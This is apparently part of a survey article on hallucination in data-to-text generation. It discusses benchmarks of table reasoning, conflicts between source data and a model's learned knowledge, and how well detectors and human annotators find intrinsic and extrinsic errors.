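Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could distinguish true sentences from false ones. Workers made a true sentence false by changing as little as possible, such as replacing "more" with "less", and the researchers checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. The best model favoured the true version in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the fluency of its sentences was only weak evidence that their logic was correct.

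That model first wrote a template with blanks for names and numbers and then filled them in, so the structure of the sentence was fixed before the numbers were chosen. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size scored 64.3 per cent. Word order can therefore have been only a small part of the problem, at least for these models. *PLOG* (2022) trained models to translate tables into logical expressions before fine-tuning them on the sentences. This raised the larger T5 model's accuracy by about 10 points on average, as measured by two automatic checkers. That is better evidence that the models lacked training in the reasoning itself.

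SciGen, the dataset from Moosavi and colleagues, is harder. It pairs tables from computer science papers with descriptions that average 116 words. The experts who chose the descriptions kept only text that a reader could derive from the table and its caption. The researchers fine-tuned BART and T5 on 200 of these pairs, then added automatically collected pairs to make larger training sets. For 58 test tables, they split each output into statements and labelled each one as correct, relevant to the table but wrong, or irrelevant to it. The last two labels roughly match intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination.

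| Model | Training pairs | Correct | Relevant but wrong | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 200 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| BART | About 13,600 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| BART | About 40,000 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| T5 | 200 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| T5 | About 13,600 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| T5 | About 40,000 | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The published figures have one decimal place, and the "relevant but wrong" column is what remains after subtracting the other two, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is still informative. More training reduced T5's irrelevant statements from 30 to 10 per cent, but the share of wrong statements about the table was as high at the end as at the start. Moosavi and colleagues suggest that T5 did worse with the largest training set than with the middle one because the extra tables came from a different field.

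### Recent tests

In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) measured how accuracy changes with table length. They put tables of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in the prompt and asked five models questions about them. The models answered in their own words, and a larger model compared each answer with the correct one. On a trial set of 350 answers, it judged more than 95 per cent correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the five models.

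| Operation | Qwen2.5 7B: 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | GPT-4o mini: 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 49 | 29 | 8 | 42 | 69 | 64 |
| Count | 65 | 37 | 12 | 71 | 50 | 32 |
| Sum | 57 | 13 | 2 | 55 | 36 | 15 |
| Average | 56 | 11 | 8 | 48 | 33 | 15 |
| Subtraction | 63 | 7 | 6 | 37 | 37 | 40 |

The small model's accuracy collapsed on every operation as the table grew. GPT-4o mini could still find single values in the longest tables, but it got only 15 per cent of sums right, which fits the idea that errors accumulate over steps. On the shortest tables, however, both models did better on sums than on lookups, which does not fit. A lookup in this benchmark can require linking one table to another, which may make it harder than it sounds. Accuracy per step is not constant, so one cannot measure it once and multiply it across steps to predict accuracy on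 a whole task.

Earlier researchers had scored the same benchmark by multiple choice and got much better results. For Qwen2.5 on the longest tables, those scores were about 30 percentage points higher for averages and 60 points higher for subtraction. A model writing a summary has no list of answers to choose from, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

Shuffling the columns had a fairly small effect, but duplicate rows cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on sums from 41 to 20 per cent, and only 27 per cent of its answers mentioned the duplicates. When Wolff and Hulsebos deleted a value needed to answer the question, about half the answers from the two models they tested mentioned the gap.

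Long inputs cause less trouble when the model only has to restate them. Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, gave models sets of 8 to 69 triples about cities and people. The scores of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B fell only moderately as the sets grew, while those of smaller models fell more. The strongest models were worse at avoiding additions than at avoiding omissions. The scores cover only 21 inputs and come from two language-model judges, one of which was also tested. Still, they suggest that length does the most damage when a claim combines many values.

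By 2026, models could run code, which should remove most arithmetic errors. Shi and colleagues gave eight models a Python sandbox and asked them questions about spreadsheets and CSV files. They had altered the files in 19 ways to make 2,340 test tasks, and human experts checked the results.

Twelve of the alterations left the correct answer unchanged. After these alterations, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed on 9.1 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed on 37 per cent. Reordering rows or columns did little harm. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations was the most damaging change for every model, and spreading the data over several sheets was the second most damaging for seven of the eight. Even when code does the arithmetic correctly, the model has to decide which rows to include.

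The other seven alterations made the question unanswerable by removing necessary data or making the data conflict, so the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. A full refusal scored 1, noting the problem but guessing anyway scored 0.5, and an ordinary answer scored 0. GPT-5.5 did best but averaged only 24 per cent. Across all the models, the average was 16.5 per cent when data were missing and 0.46 per cent when data conflicted.

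The last figure matters for summaries because real databases contain conflicts. If one field gave Northport 102 points and another gave 103, these models would almost always pick one without comment, and the summary would contradict the other field. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) separates noticing such an error from handling it correctly. It compares answers on the original tables with answers on the same tables after people marked or repaired the errors.

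The trend in these studies is fairly clear. Arithmetic has become less of an obstacle, and models now have more difficulty establishing what the data mean before calculating anything. However, stronger models have come out since August 2026, and answering a question about a spreadsheet is a different task from summarising it.

### When stored knowledge overrides the source

A model can also contradict a value that it only has to copy. If the source gives one date for a battle and the model learned another in pretraining, the summary may give the learned date. Researchers call this mismatch between the source and the model's parametric knowledge a context–memory conflict.

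Bayes' rule, used earlier to explain additions, also explains how a model can resolve such a conflict wrongly. Suppose the model's prior gives a probability of 0.9 to the remembered date and 0.0001 to the date in the source. The evidence from the source must then favour the source's date by more than 9,000 to 1 to make it the more probable output. A model that copies reliably can easily meet that threshold, but a less reliable one will sometimes write the remembered date.

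*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests a related effect with everyday questions. In one, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models advise walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. In a second test, models chose between two similar scientists after a fact had ruled one out. They often chose the wrong one, even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

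The paper also gives a proof that a frequent association can outweigh the evidence in a prompt. The proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence, but their questions were written to trick the models, and none involves describing a table.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues tested the conflict directly in data-to-text generation. They started from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local topics, and converted the answers into 1,023 sets of factual triples. They made counterfactual sets by swapping in other real names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional sets by swapping in invented ones. The three kinds totalled 2,847 sets, each with one to nine triples. Without fine-tuning them, the researchers prompted nine open models, with 1.7 to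 122 billion parameters, to put each set into words in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

Another model, Kimi K3, scored every text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the 912 factual sets that had both a fictional and a counterfactual version:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
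| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual input lowered the average score by 0.049 points before rounding. The gap between texts in English, which averaged 4.87, and those in Upper Sorbian, which averaged 3.46, was nearly 30 times as large. An extra instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, lowered the overall average by only 0.012.

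The size of the penalty depended on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores for the same texts gave a penalty of 0.177, more than three times as high as Kimi's. Kimi agreed more closely with human scores, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with DeepSeek's 0.35 on 108 texts that had not been used to tune the judges' instructions. A study that relied on DeepSeek alone would have reported a clear conflict between memory and data, although much of the measured effect came from the judge.

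The true penalty may be smaller than 0.049 and could well be zero. On the 648 texts that people also scored, Kimi scored more generously than they did, by 0.35 points for factual input but only 0.16 for counterfactual input. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty, although it does not transfer exactly to the full set because the researchers picked many difficult texts for this sample.

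One objection is that the models may not have learned the local facts, and so had no knowledge that could override the source. When asked to classify the triples as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right 54 per cent of the time, and the small models were close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers therefore also grouped the results by how each model had classified the input. Large models scored 4.94 on input they classified as factual and 4.92 on input they classified as counterfactual. Medium models did slightly better on the input they classified as counterfactual. Only the small models, whose classifications were barely better than chance, did clearly worse on it. The objection may still hold for very famous facts, which this dataset mostly avoids.

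Individual cases show that models do sometimes override the data they were given. One set of triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical date, despite instructions to use only the triples and preserve every value. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, on the grounds that he had not yet been born.

In ordinary use, this failure does most harm when the source is right and what the model learned in training is out of date, for instance after a company has changed its chief executive. It appears to be rare in recent models, and much less common than misreading a table. The rate may differ for fine-tuned models, since none of the nine models was fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning could make a model more likely to copy from the source, or it could add new learned patterns that compete with the source.

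### Whether each kind has its own cause

Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic hallucinations come from how a model represents the input and extrinsic ones from its decoder. The cases above only partly fit that division, because each of the main causes can produce both kinds.

| Cause | Intrinsic example | Extrinsic example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or miscalculating | "Northport led at half-time" | The film *Bird* won the most awards at a festival, from a table that lists only *Bird*'s awards |
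| Information missing from the source | Simonds received 22.38 per cent, in place of the 7.54 in the table | An actor's name for a role whose actor the source omits |
| Parametric knowledge | The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, when the source says 2013 | Austria is "in the heart of Europe", from a triple that gives only an invented short name |
| Habits learned from references | The Rockets won "on the road", when the source lists them as the home team | "A sold-out crowd" |

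The *Bird* example comes from Onderková and colleagues. The model misread the table just as it might misread a score, but the source had no data on other films, so it could not contradict the claim. Whether a mistake is intrinsic or extrinsic often depends on what else the source contains. If the source had an attendance field showing empty seats, the claim of a sold-out crowd would contradict it, though the model would have written the claim for the same reason.

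Source–reference divergence mostly leads models to add unsupported material, while misreading the data mostly produces contradictions. Sundararajan and colleagues gave 40 difficult ToTTo tables to two fine-tuned T5 models and two prompted Llama 2 models. Annotators classed none of the T5 models' 84 errors as additions, compared with 12 of the Llama models' 95. ToTTo's references contain little unsupported material, so T5 was less likely to learn to add it, but it could still pick the wrong cells.

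A label of "intrinsic" therefore makes misreading a more likely explanation but does not prove it. Changing the source is a better test. Raising Northport's first-quarter score from 28 to 38 would put Northport ahead 60–54 at half-time and make "led" correct. Cutting it to 10 and adding the 18 points to the fourth quarter would leave the final score the same, but Northport would trail by 22 at half-time. A model that still wrote "led" would probably be guessing the half-time leader from the final result, and better arithmetic would not correct that.

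## How hallucinations are detected and which kind is harder to find

A hallucination detector compares a summary with its source and marks what the source does not support. In the Northport summary, a perfect detector would mark the 18–4 record, the half-time lead and the sold-out crowd, and leave the final score and the 10-point margin unmarked.

### Matching names and numbers to cells

The simplest detector searches the table for each name and number in the summary. For the Northport game, it finds both team names and the numbers 18, 102 and 96. It doesn't find a 4, so it correctly marks the season record as an error. It doesn't find a 10 either, so it also marks the second-half margin, which is a false alarm. It misses the other two errors, "sold-out crowd" and "led at half-time", because they contain no name or number.

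Small choices in the matching rules change this result. If the detector counts parts of numbers as matches, it finds the 4 inside Eastvale's 24 and the 10 inside 102, and marks nothing. It also doesn't check what a number refers to, so "Eastvale beat Northport 102–96" passes.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful matcher in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. It is part of HALO, a commercial system from FlowX.AI that extracts fields from documents such as insurance claims. The system scores each extracted amount on four checks: 0.30 for an exact match in the source, 0.40 for a match next to the right label (such as "Total Due"), 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. A correct total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If two digits are swapped, giving €1,243.56, the amount passes only the format and size checks and scores 0.30. The system also allows approximate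 matches to handle formatting differences. This is risky for numbers because seven of the eight characters in the wrong total appear in the same order in the correct one.

The company tested a simplified version of the matcher on RAGTruth. Three measures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really contain a hallucination, recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, and F1 combines them:

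F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On RAGTruth's 900 data-to-text test responses, the matcher had a precision of 0.654, a recall of 0.952 and an F1 of 0.776. Răduță and colleagues describe this as a strong result for structured records.

However, a detector that flags every response gets a slightly higher F1 than the matcher. The published figures imply that about 579 of the 900 responses contain a hallucination, so flagging all 900 gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.643 and an F1 of 0.783. The matcher flags about 843 responses, and about half of the 57 or so that it clears contain a hallucination.

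Given one hallucinated and one clean data-to-text response, the matcher ranks the hallucinated one as riskier 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This measure is called AUROC, and unlike F1 it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging. Across all three RAGTruth tasks, the matcher's AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini on the same responses. Averaging the matcher's score with either model's score lowered the AUROC slightly. The matcher may still be useful for checking single extracted values, as it was designed to do, rather than prose.

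### Extracting facts, and the PARENT score

Wiseman and colleagues proposed a method for RotoWire that checks what each number refers to. An extraction model takes a name and a number from the same sentence and predicts which type of record connects them, if any. For Northport and 4, it should predict losses. The data give 5 losses, so the claim is wrong. For "Eastvale beat Northport 102–96", it should connect Eastvale with 102 points. The data give Eastvale 96, so the comparison reveals an error that simple matching misses. The share of extracted facts that match the table rose when Wang removed unsupported sentences from RotoWire's reference summaries.

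On the Northport summary, this method also finds one of the three errors, but without the false alarm. No record type covers a second-half margin, so the extraction model should ignore the 10. It ignores the crowd and the half-time lead for the same reason, so the method is poor at detecting extrinsic hallucinations. It also needs a new extraction model for each dataset, and any mistake by that model counts as a mistake in the summary.

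PARENT, from Dhingra and colleagues, compares phrases instead of facts. They designed it for datasets like WikiBio, where BLEU penalises a faithful output for leaving out details that only the reference contains. For each phrase g in the output, let r(g) be 1 if the reference contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(g) be the share of its words that occur in the table. The phrase earns

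credit(g) = r(g) + (1 − r(g)) × w(g).

A phrase from the reference therefore earns full credit, and any other phrase earns credit according to how many of its words come from the table. Averaging the credit over all phrases of n words gives Pₙ, and

precision = exp(¼ log P₁ + ¼ log P₂ + ¼ log P₃ + ¼ log P₄).

For a phrase that occurs more often in the output than in the reference, r(g) is a fraction. A separate recall score measures how much of the reference and the table the output covers.

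Suppose the reference is "Northport scored 102" and the output is "Eastvale scored 102". Each single word gets full credit, because "Eastvale" is in the table and the other two words are in the reference, so P₁ is 1. "Eastvale scored" gets 0.5 and "scored 102" gets 1, so P₂ is 0.75. The whole phrase gets 0.67. The geometric mean over these three lengths is 0.79, which is high for a false sentence. Only the team name is wrong, and PARENT does not check which team the 102 belongs to.

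Like BLEU, PARENT gives full credit to an unsupported phrase if the reference contains it. Its score is useful for comparing systems over many outputs, but it doesn't show which claims to distrust.

### Entailment in two directions

An entailment model can judge wording that never appears in the table. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, use one to check for both hallucination and omission:

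1. Simple templates turn each fact into a sentence, such as "Northport have lost 5 games".
2. To find omissions, the generated text is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. If the text doesn't entail a fact, the text omits it.
3. To find hallucinations, all the facts together are the premise and the whole text is the hypothesis. If the facts don't entail the text, the text contains a hallucination.

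Each text then falls into one of four groups: correct, omission, hallucination, or both omission and hallucination. For the Northport game, step 2 should report Reyes's 31 points as missing, but it would also report the third-quarter score, the fourth-quarter score and every other fact that a good summary leaves out. Dušek and Kasner point out this limit and recommend that tasks that select facts be checked only for hallucinations, or be checked for omissions against a list of the facts the text was supposed to include.

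Step 3 gives one verdict for the whole text, so it wouldn't show which claim caused the Northport summary to fail. A user can avoid this by splitting the summary into claims first. The model should then reject the 18–4 record, because the premise gives 5 losses, and find that nothing in the premise entails the sold-out crowd. Its verdict on the half-time claim is less certain, because it would have to add up the quarter scores.

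The method worked well on short descriptions, agreeing with a hand-written checking script on 93 per cent of outputs for E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions with only eight attributes. On WebNLG, which covers many more topics, it agreed with crowdworkers' ratings a little over 75 per cent of the time. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and concluded that the entailment model had been right in 42 of the WebNLG cases and 45 of the E2E cases, so its true accuracy is probably higher than these agreement rates.

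They also compared the entailment model with the hand-written script on restaurant texts that experts had annotated. On the output of one generation system, the script was right 99.5 per cent of the time and the entailment model 97.8 per cent. On texts written by people, which vary more in wording, the script scored 88.5 per cent and the entailment model 70.0 per cent. Rules written for one narrow domain can evidently beat a general model in that domain, but they must be rewritten for each new one.

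Accuracy depends on the templates too. With one universal template ("The area of Blue Spice is riverside"), accuracy on the system's output fell from 97.8 to 83.3 per cent, and nearly two-thirds of the texts the model flagged were correct. The model also rejected reasonable rewordings, such as "cheap" for a price below £20.

### Asking questions of the table

Another approach, which can in principle both detect an error and identify its kind, turns each claim into a question and compares the summary's answer with the table's. For example, one model turns "Northport (18–4)" into the question "How many games have Northport lost?" The summary's answer is 4. A second model answers the same question from the table and should get 5, so the answers conflict and the claim is an intrinsic hallucination. For the claim about the crowd, the second model should indicate that the table doesn't contain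 the answer, which makes the claim an extrinsic hallucination.

The method depends on the second model's ability to answer questions from tables, but Wolff and Hulsebos found that small models often get sums wrong on long tables. Shi and colleagues also found that models usually answer even when the data are missing. If the second model also gives the unsupported answer that the game was sold out, the two answers agree and the method misses the hallucination.

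Running code would solve the first problem for claims that need arithmetic. The Prolog tool from Onderková and Dušek works this way, although it sometimes translates a claim into a faulty query.

### Detectors that mark words

The newest detectors mark the unsupported words. Niu and colleagues trained one by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on RAGTruth. Given a source and a response, it is trained to list the passages that annotators had marked. For the Northport summary, the ideal output would be "18–4", "sold-out crowd" and "led at half-time". Other trained detectors classify each token as supported or hallucinated instead of producing a list.

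A prompted model does the same job without training. The prompt contains the data, the text, a list of error categories and some rules, for instance that rounding is acceptable. The model returns a list of errors, each with the faulty words, a category and a reason. Many researchers ask for the reason first so the model can base the category on it.

Niu and colleagues compared several detectors on whether they could identify responses with at least one hallucination. Two of them work differently from those above. SelfCheckGPT generates three more responses from the same model and checks whether they agree with the first, and LMvLM has one model cross-examine another. These are the results for data-to-text, with the flag-everything baseline added:

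| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every response | 64.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 64.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 65.1 | 95.5 | 77.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 68.2 | 82.8 | 74.8 |
| LMvLM | 68.0 | 76.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 85.4 | 91.0 | 88.1 |

GPT-4-turbo scored the same as a detector that flags everything, and only the trained detector clearly beat the baseline. Methods like SelfCheckGPT have a particular problem with fine-tuned summarisers, because they rely on a model's invented claims varying from one sample to the next. If fine-tuning has trained a model to mention a sold-out crowd in every report, the extra samples will repeat the claim and make it look reliable.

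Finding the exact hallucinated words was much harder. The trained detector's character-level F1 on data-to-text fell to 53.5. GPT-4-turbo scored 28.2, with a precision of 17.9, so annotators had accepted more than four-fifths of the text it marked. These results date from January 2024, and newer models do considerably better.

### SHAM-Bench

In October 2026, Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared newer detectors on 6,461 texts from six datasets. The texts include question answering, translation, biographies and news summaries as well as the 900 data-to-text responses from RAGTruth. These are the results for marking the right words in the data-to-text responses:

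| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.654 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.528 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, without reasoning | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.321 |
| FAVA, trained on artificial errors | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.243 |
| PsiloQA, trained on question answering | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.089 |

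GPT-5-mini's F1 rose by about two-thirds when it reasoned before answering, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.511 with reasoning, close to GPT-5-mini's score.

These scores are averages over responses. A response without hallucinations apparently scores 1 if the detector marks nothing in it and 0 if it marks anything. About 321 of the 900 responses contain no hallucinations, so a detector that never marked a word would score about 0.36. The top three rows of the table are well above that level, and the bottom three are below it.

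The same effect complicates the paper's main finding, that trained detectors perform worse outside the dataset they were trained on. The RAGTruth-trained Llama 2 scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's news summaries, but 0.323 and 0.357 on two other sets of news summaries. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because about 77 per cent of the RAGTruth summaries are clean, compared with 9 per cent in one of the other sets. Comparing two detectors on the same texts avoids this problem, and the finding still holds. Prompted GPT-5-mini scored lower than the trained detector on RAGTruth's news summaries (0.541) but higher on both of the other sets (0.387 and 0.514).

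Huang and Lane attribute the weakness partly to how common hallucinations are in each training set. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, and the detector trained on that set marks too little elsewhere. In PsiloQA's training set, 96 per cent of the examples contain a hallucination, so the detector trained on it marks too much. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) adds that each RAGTruth task may have quirks that a detector could learn to exploit.

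Structured input also causes problems for detectors built for prose. AlignScore, which judges whole sentences, did well on news but scored only 0.290 on data-to-text. It raised many false alarms, which Huang and Lane attribute to a lack of JSON in its training data. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) reports similarly high recall and low precision for another detector, which splits a source into chunks before checking a claim. A chunk of JSON can easily lose the label or name that explains its values.

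A prompted reasoning model is the safer starting point for someone with a new kind of table and no annotated examples, but a trained detector is more accurate if the new data resemble its training data.

### How well people do the same task

Detectors' scores depend on human annotations, which are less reliable than one might expect. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had people and six language models mark errors in 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football matches. They first tested 230 crowdworkers and accepted only the 50 whose marks agreed well with the researchers' own. The error categories were contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other.

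F1 was calculated in two ways. Soft F1 counts a match whenever a model marks the same words as the crowdworker, and hard F1 also requires the same category.

| Model | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.462 | 0.277 |
| o3-mini | 0.457 | 0.330 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.449 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.392 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.377 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 0.345 | 0.206 |

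These low scores are not far below the researchers' agreement with one another, which averaged an F1 of 0.444 when seven of them marked the same 12 texts. The strongest models roughly matched the level of agreement between two crowdworkers.

The researchers then judged a sample of annotations without knowing which model had made them. They accepted 49.5 per cent of the models' annotations, which included some from a separate test on propaganda. In a similar check of 108 crowdworker annotations from the data-to-text task, they accepted 45 per cent in full. Of the rest, 31 were wrong, 17 had the wrong category, 4 were partly right and 7 were undecidable. A detector may therefore be right when it disagrees with a crowdworker.

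Some of the models' mistakes came from misreading the data, such as reporting that the source had no wind speeds when it did. Others came from being too strict, for instance about rounded values. Detailed instructions helped, and without them Llama 3.3's hard F1 on a development set fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Adding five worked examples helped Llama 3.3 but made DeepSeek-R1 worse.

Cost favours the models heavily. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

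Huang and Lane found a similar problem with human labels. A prompted GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75 per cent of the passages that annotators had marked in SHAM-Bench. GPT-5.4 then classified the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini had missed, and attributed 64 per cent to annotator errors. No person checked that figure, and GPT-5.4 may be biased in favour of another model from the same company, but the figure is consistent with the results from the crowdworkers.

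### The claim that intrinsic hallucinations are easier to detect

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) makes the common claim that intrinsic hallucinations are often easier to detect than extrinsic ones. An intrinsic hallucination, such as a summary that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document places it in Paris, can be detected by comparing the summary with the source, while detecting an extrinsic one often requires outside knowledge. The paper gives no measurements for the claim.

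Whether intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations are harder to detect depends on the checker's task. The checker may need to notice that the source doesn't support a statement, identify the kind of hallucination, or decide whether the statement is true in the world. These tasks also differ in overall difficulty.

### Noticing that a claim is unsupported

Outside knowledge is not needed for this task. To notice that the source doesn't support a sold-out crowd, a checker only has to see that no field covers attendance. How hard that is depends on the claim, and both kinds of hallucination include easy and hard cases:

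| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | Northport's record is 18–4: one field gives 5 losses | Northport led at half-time: four lookups, two sums and a comparison |
| **Extrinsic** | Okafor scored 12: the name is not in the data | Reyes was the game's top scorer: the list of players is incomplete |

A name search catches Okafor, but the claim about Reyes looks supported to a checker who doesn't notice the gap in the list. So an invented name can be much easier to catch than a contradiction that takes arithmetic to find.

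Measuring detectors separately on intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations would show which cases are more common in practice, and RAGTruth's labels make this possible. Niu and colleagues chart recall for each of their four categories and conclude that detectors found evident hallucinations more reliably than subtle ones. Both of those groups contain intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so this comparison does not separate the two kinds. They could not calculate precision by category because their detectors did not classify the errors they found.

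Later work on the same dataset often doesn't distinguish between kinds of hallucination. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) merges the four categories into a single label and acknowledges this as a limitation. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), which includes data-to-text, also reports only whether each response contains a hallucination. Separate results for each kind therefore seem scarce, even where the labels exist.

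The passages that GPT-5-mini missed in SHAM-Bench offer some indirect evidence. Leaving aside the supposed labelling errors, GPT-5.4 classed them as follows:

| Type of missed passage | Share of all missed passages | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | Either |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | Mostly extrinsic |
| Misattribution, such as a fact given to the wrong entity | 7% | Mostly intrinsic |
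| Subjective language, such as "cosy" | 3% | Extrinsic |

Unsupported details and subjective language together make up 14 per cent, twice the share of misattribution. This slightly favours the common claim, but the figures cover all six tasks, and Huang and Lane don't report how many passages of each type GPT-5-mini found. If most hallucinations in the benchmark are extrinsic, most of the missed ones will be too, even if both kinds are equally easy to find.

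### Agreement between annotators

If extrinsic hallucinations were harder to notice, people should agree less about them. Song and colleagues (August 2026) appear to have found exactly that. Three of the researchers marked errors in 240 texts, and their agreement was 0.810 for incorrect facts but only 0.498 for uncheckable ones. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

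Those two figures describe agreement on the average number of errors for each system. The same study also measured agreement at two finer levels:

| What the annotators had to agree on | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per system | 0.810 | 0.498 | −0.072 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.549 | 0.530 | 0.033 |
| Which words are wrong | 0.370 | 0.399 | 0.020 |

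The gap in agreement between incorrect and uncheckable facts almost disappears for individual texts and is slightly reversed for individual words. The last row is the most relevant because a detector has to find the words themselves, and it gives no reason to think that extrinsic errors are harder for people to notice. Only the misleading category has agreement close to chance at every level.

The gap in the first row may arise because alpha compares the disagreement between annotators (Dₒ) with the overall spread of the scores (Dₑ). If Dₒ is 0.1, alpha is 0.90 when Dₑ is 1 but 0.50 when Dₑ is 0.2. Uncheckable facts were less common in these texts, so the systems may have differed less in how many they produced.

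Language models used as judges disagreed more about uncheckable facts than about incorrect ones. On the 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 284 incorrect facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 371. GPT-5.1 marked 80 uncheckable facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 25. Over a larger set of texts, the two models' counts per text had a correlation of 0.68 for incorrect facts and 0.26 for uncheckable ones.

The pattern varies with the data, though. On the Wikidata descriptions, where additions make up a larger share of the errors, the two judges agreed more on uncheckable facts (0.75) than on incorrect ones (0.52). Correlations between GPT-5.1 and the human annotators were also higher for uncheckable facts in three of the five domains. Each correlation is based on only four systems, so none is reliable by itself, but together they don't support a general rule.

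### Naming the kind

The two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, may have flagged many of the same errors but labelled them differently. In the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 facts as uncheckable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as uncheckable and 57 as misleading.

The difference between soft and hard F1 in Kasner and colleagues' study measures how much a model's score falls when it must also put each error in the right category. O3-mini lost 28 per cent of its score and Llama 3.3 lost 52 per cent. Their manual check found that models often identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category, for example by calling a contradiction incoherent. Some of these confusions among the six categories are unrelated to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, so the figures overstate how often a model would confuse the two.

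Entailment models are also unreliable at this task, although their output labels correspond to the definitions of the two kinds of hallucination. In one of Dušek and Kasner's examples, the input facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the river. The generated text includes the claim that you can bring your kids there. Neither fact rules that out, so the claim is extrinsic and the correct label is neutral. The model assigned a probability of 0.72 to contradiction and 0.17 to neutral, perhaps because it had learned that pubs are unsuitable for children. Merimi and colleagues' entailment model made the same kind of mistake, scoring invented actors as contradictions.

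This doesn't affect Dušek and Kasner's method, which only checks whether the facts entail the text. But anyone who uses the contradiction score to count intrinsic hallucinations will include some extrinsic ones. A detector can therefore be good at finding unsupported claims and still give a misleading estimate of which kind a model produces.

### Deciding whether a claim is true

The common claim that extrinsic hallucinations are harder to detect is strongest for checking whether a statement is true. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, so if the source correctly lists five losses for Northport, a summary that gives the team's record as 18–4 must be wrong. An extrinsic hallucination, such as an attendance figure that isn't in the source, has to be checked against other information.

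Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, apply the distinction between faithfulness and factuality to question answering, where a short reference answer takes the place of the source. An answer that adds a true detail fails the faithfulness standard because the reference doesn't entail that detail, but it passes the factual standard, which rules out only contradictions of the reference and specific false claims.

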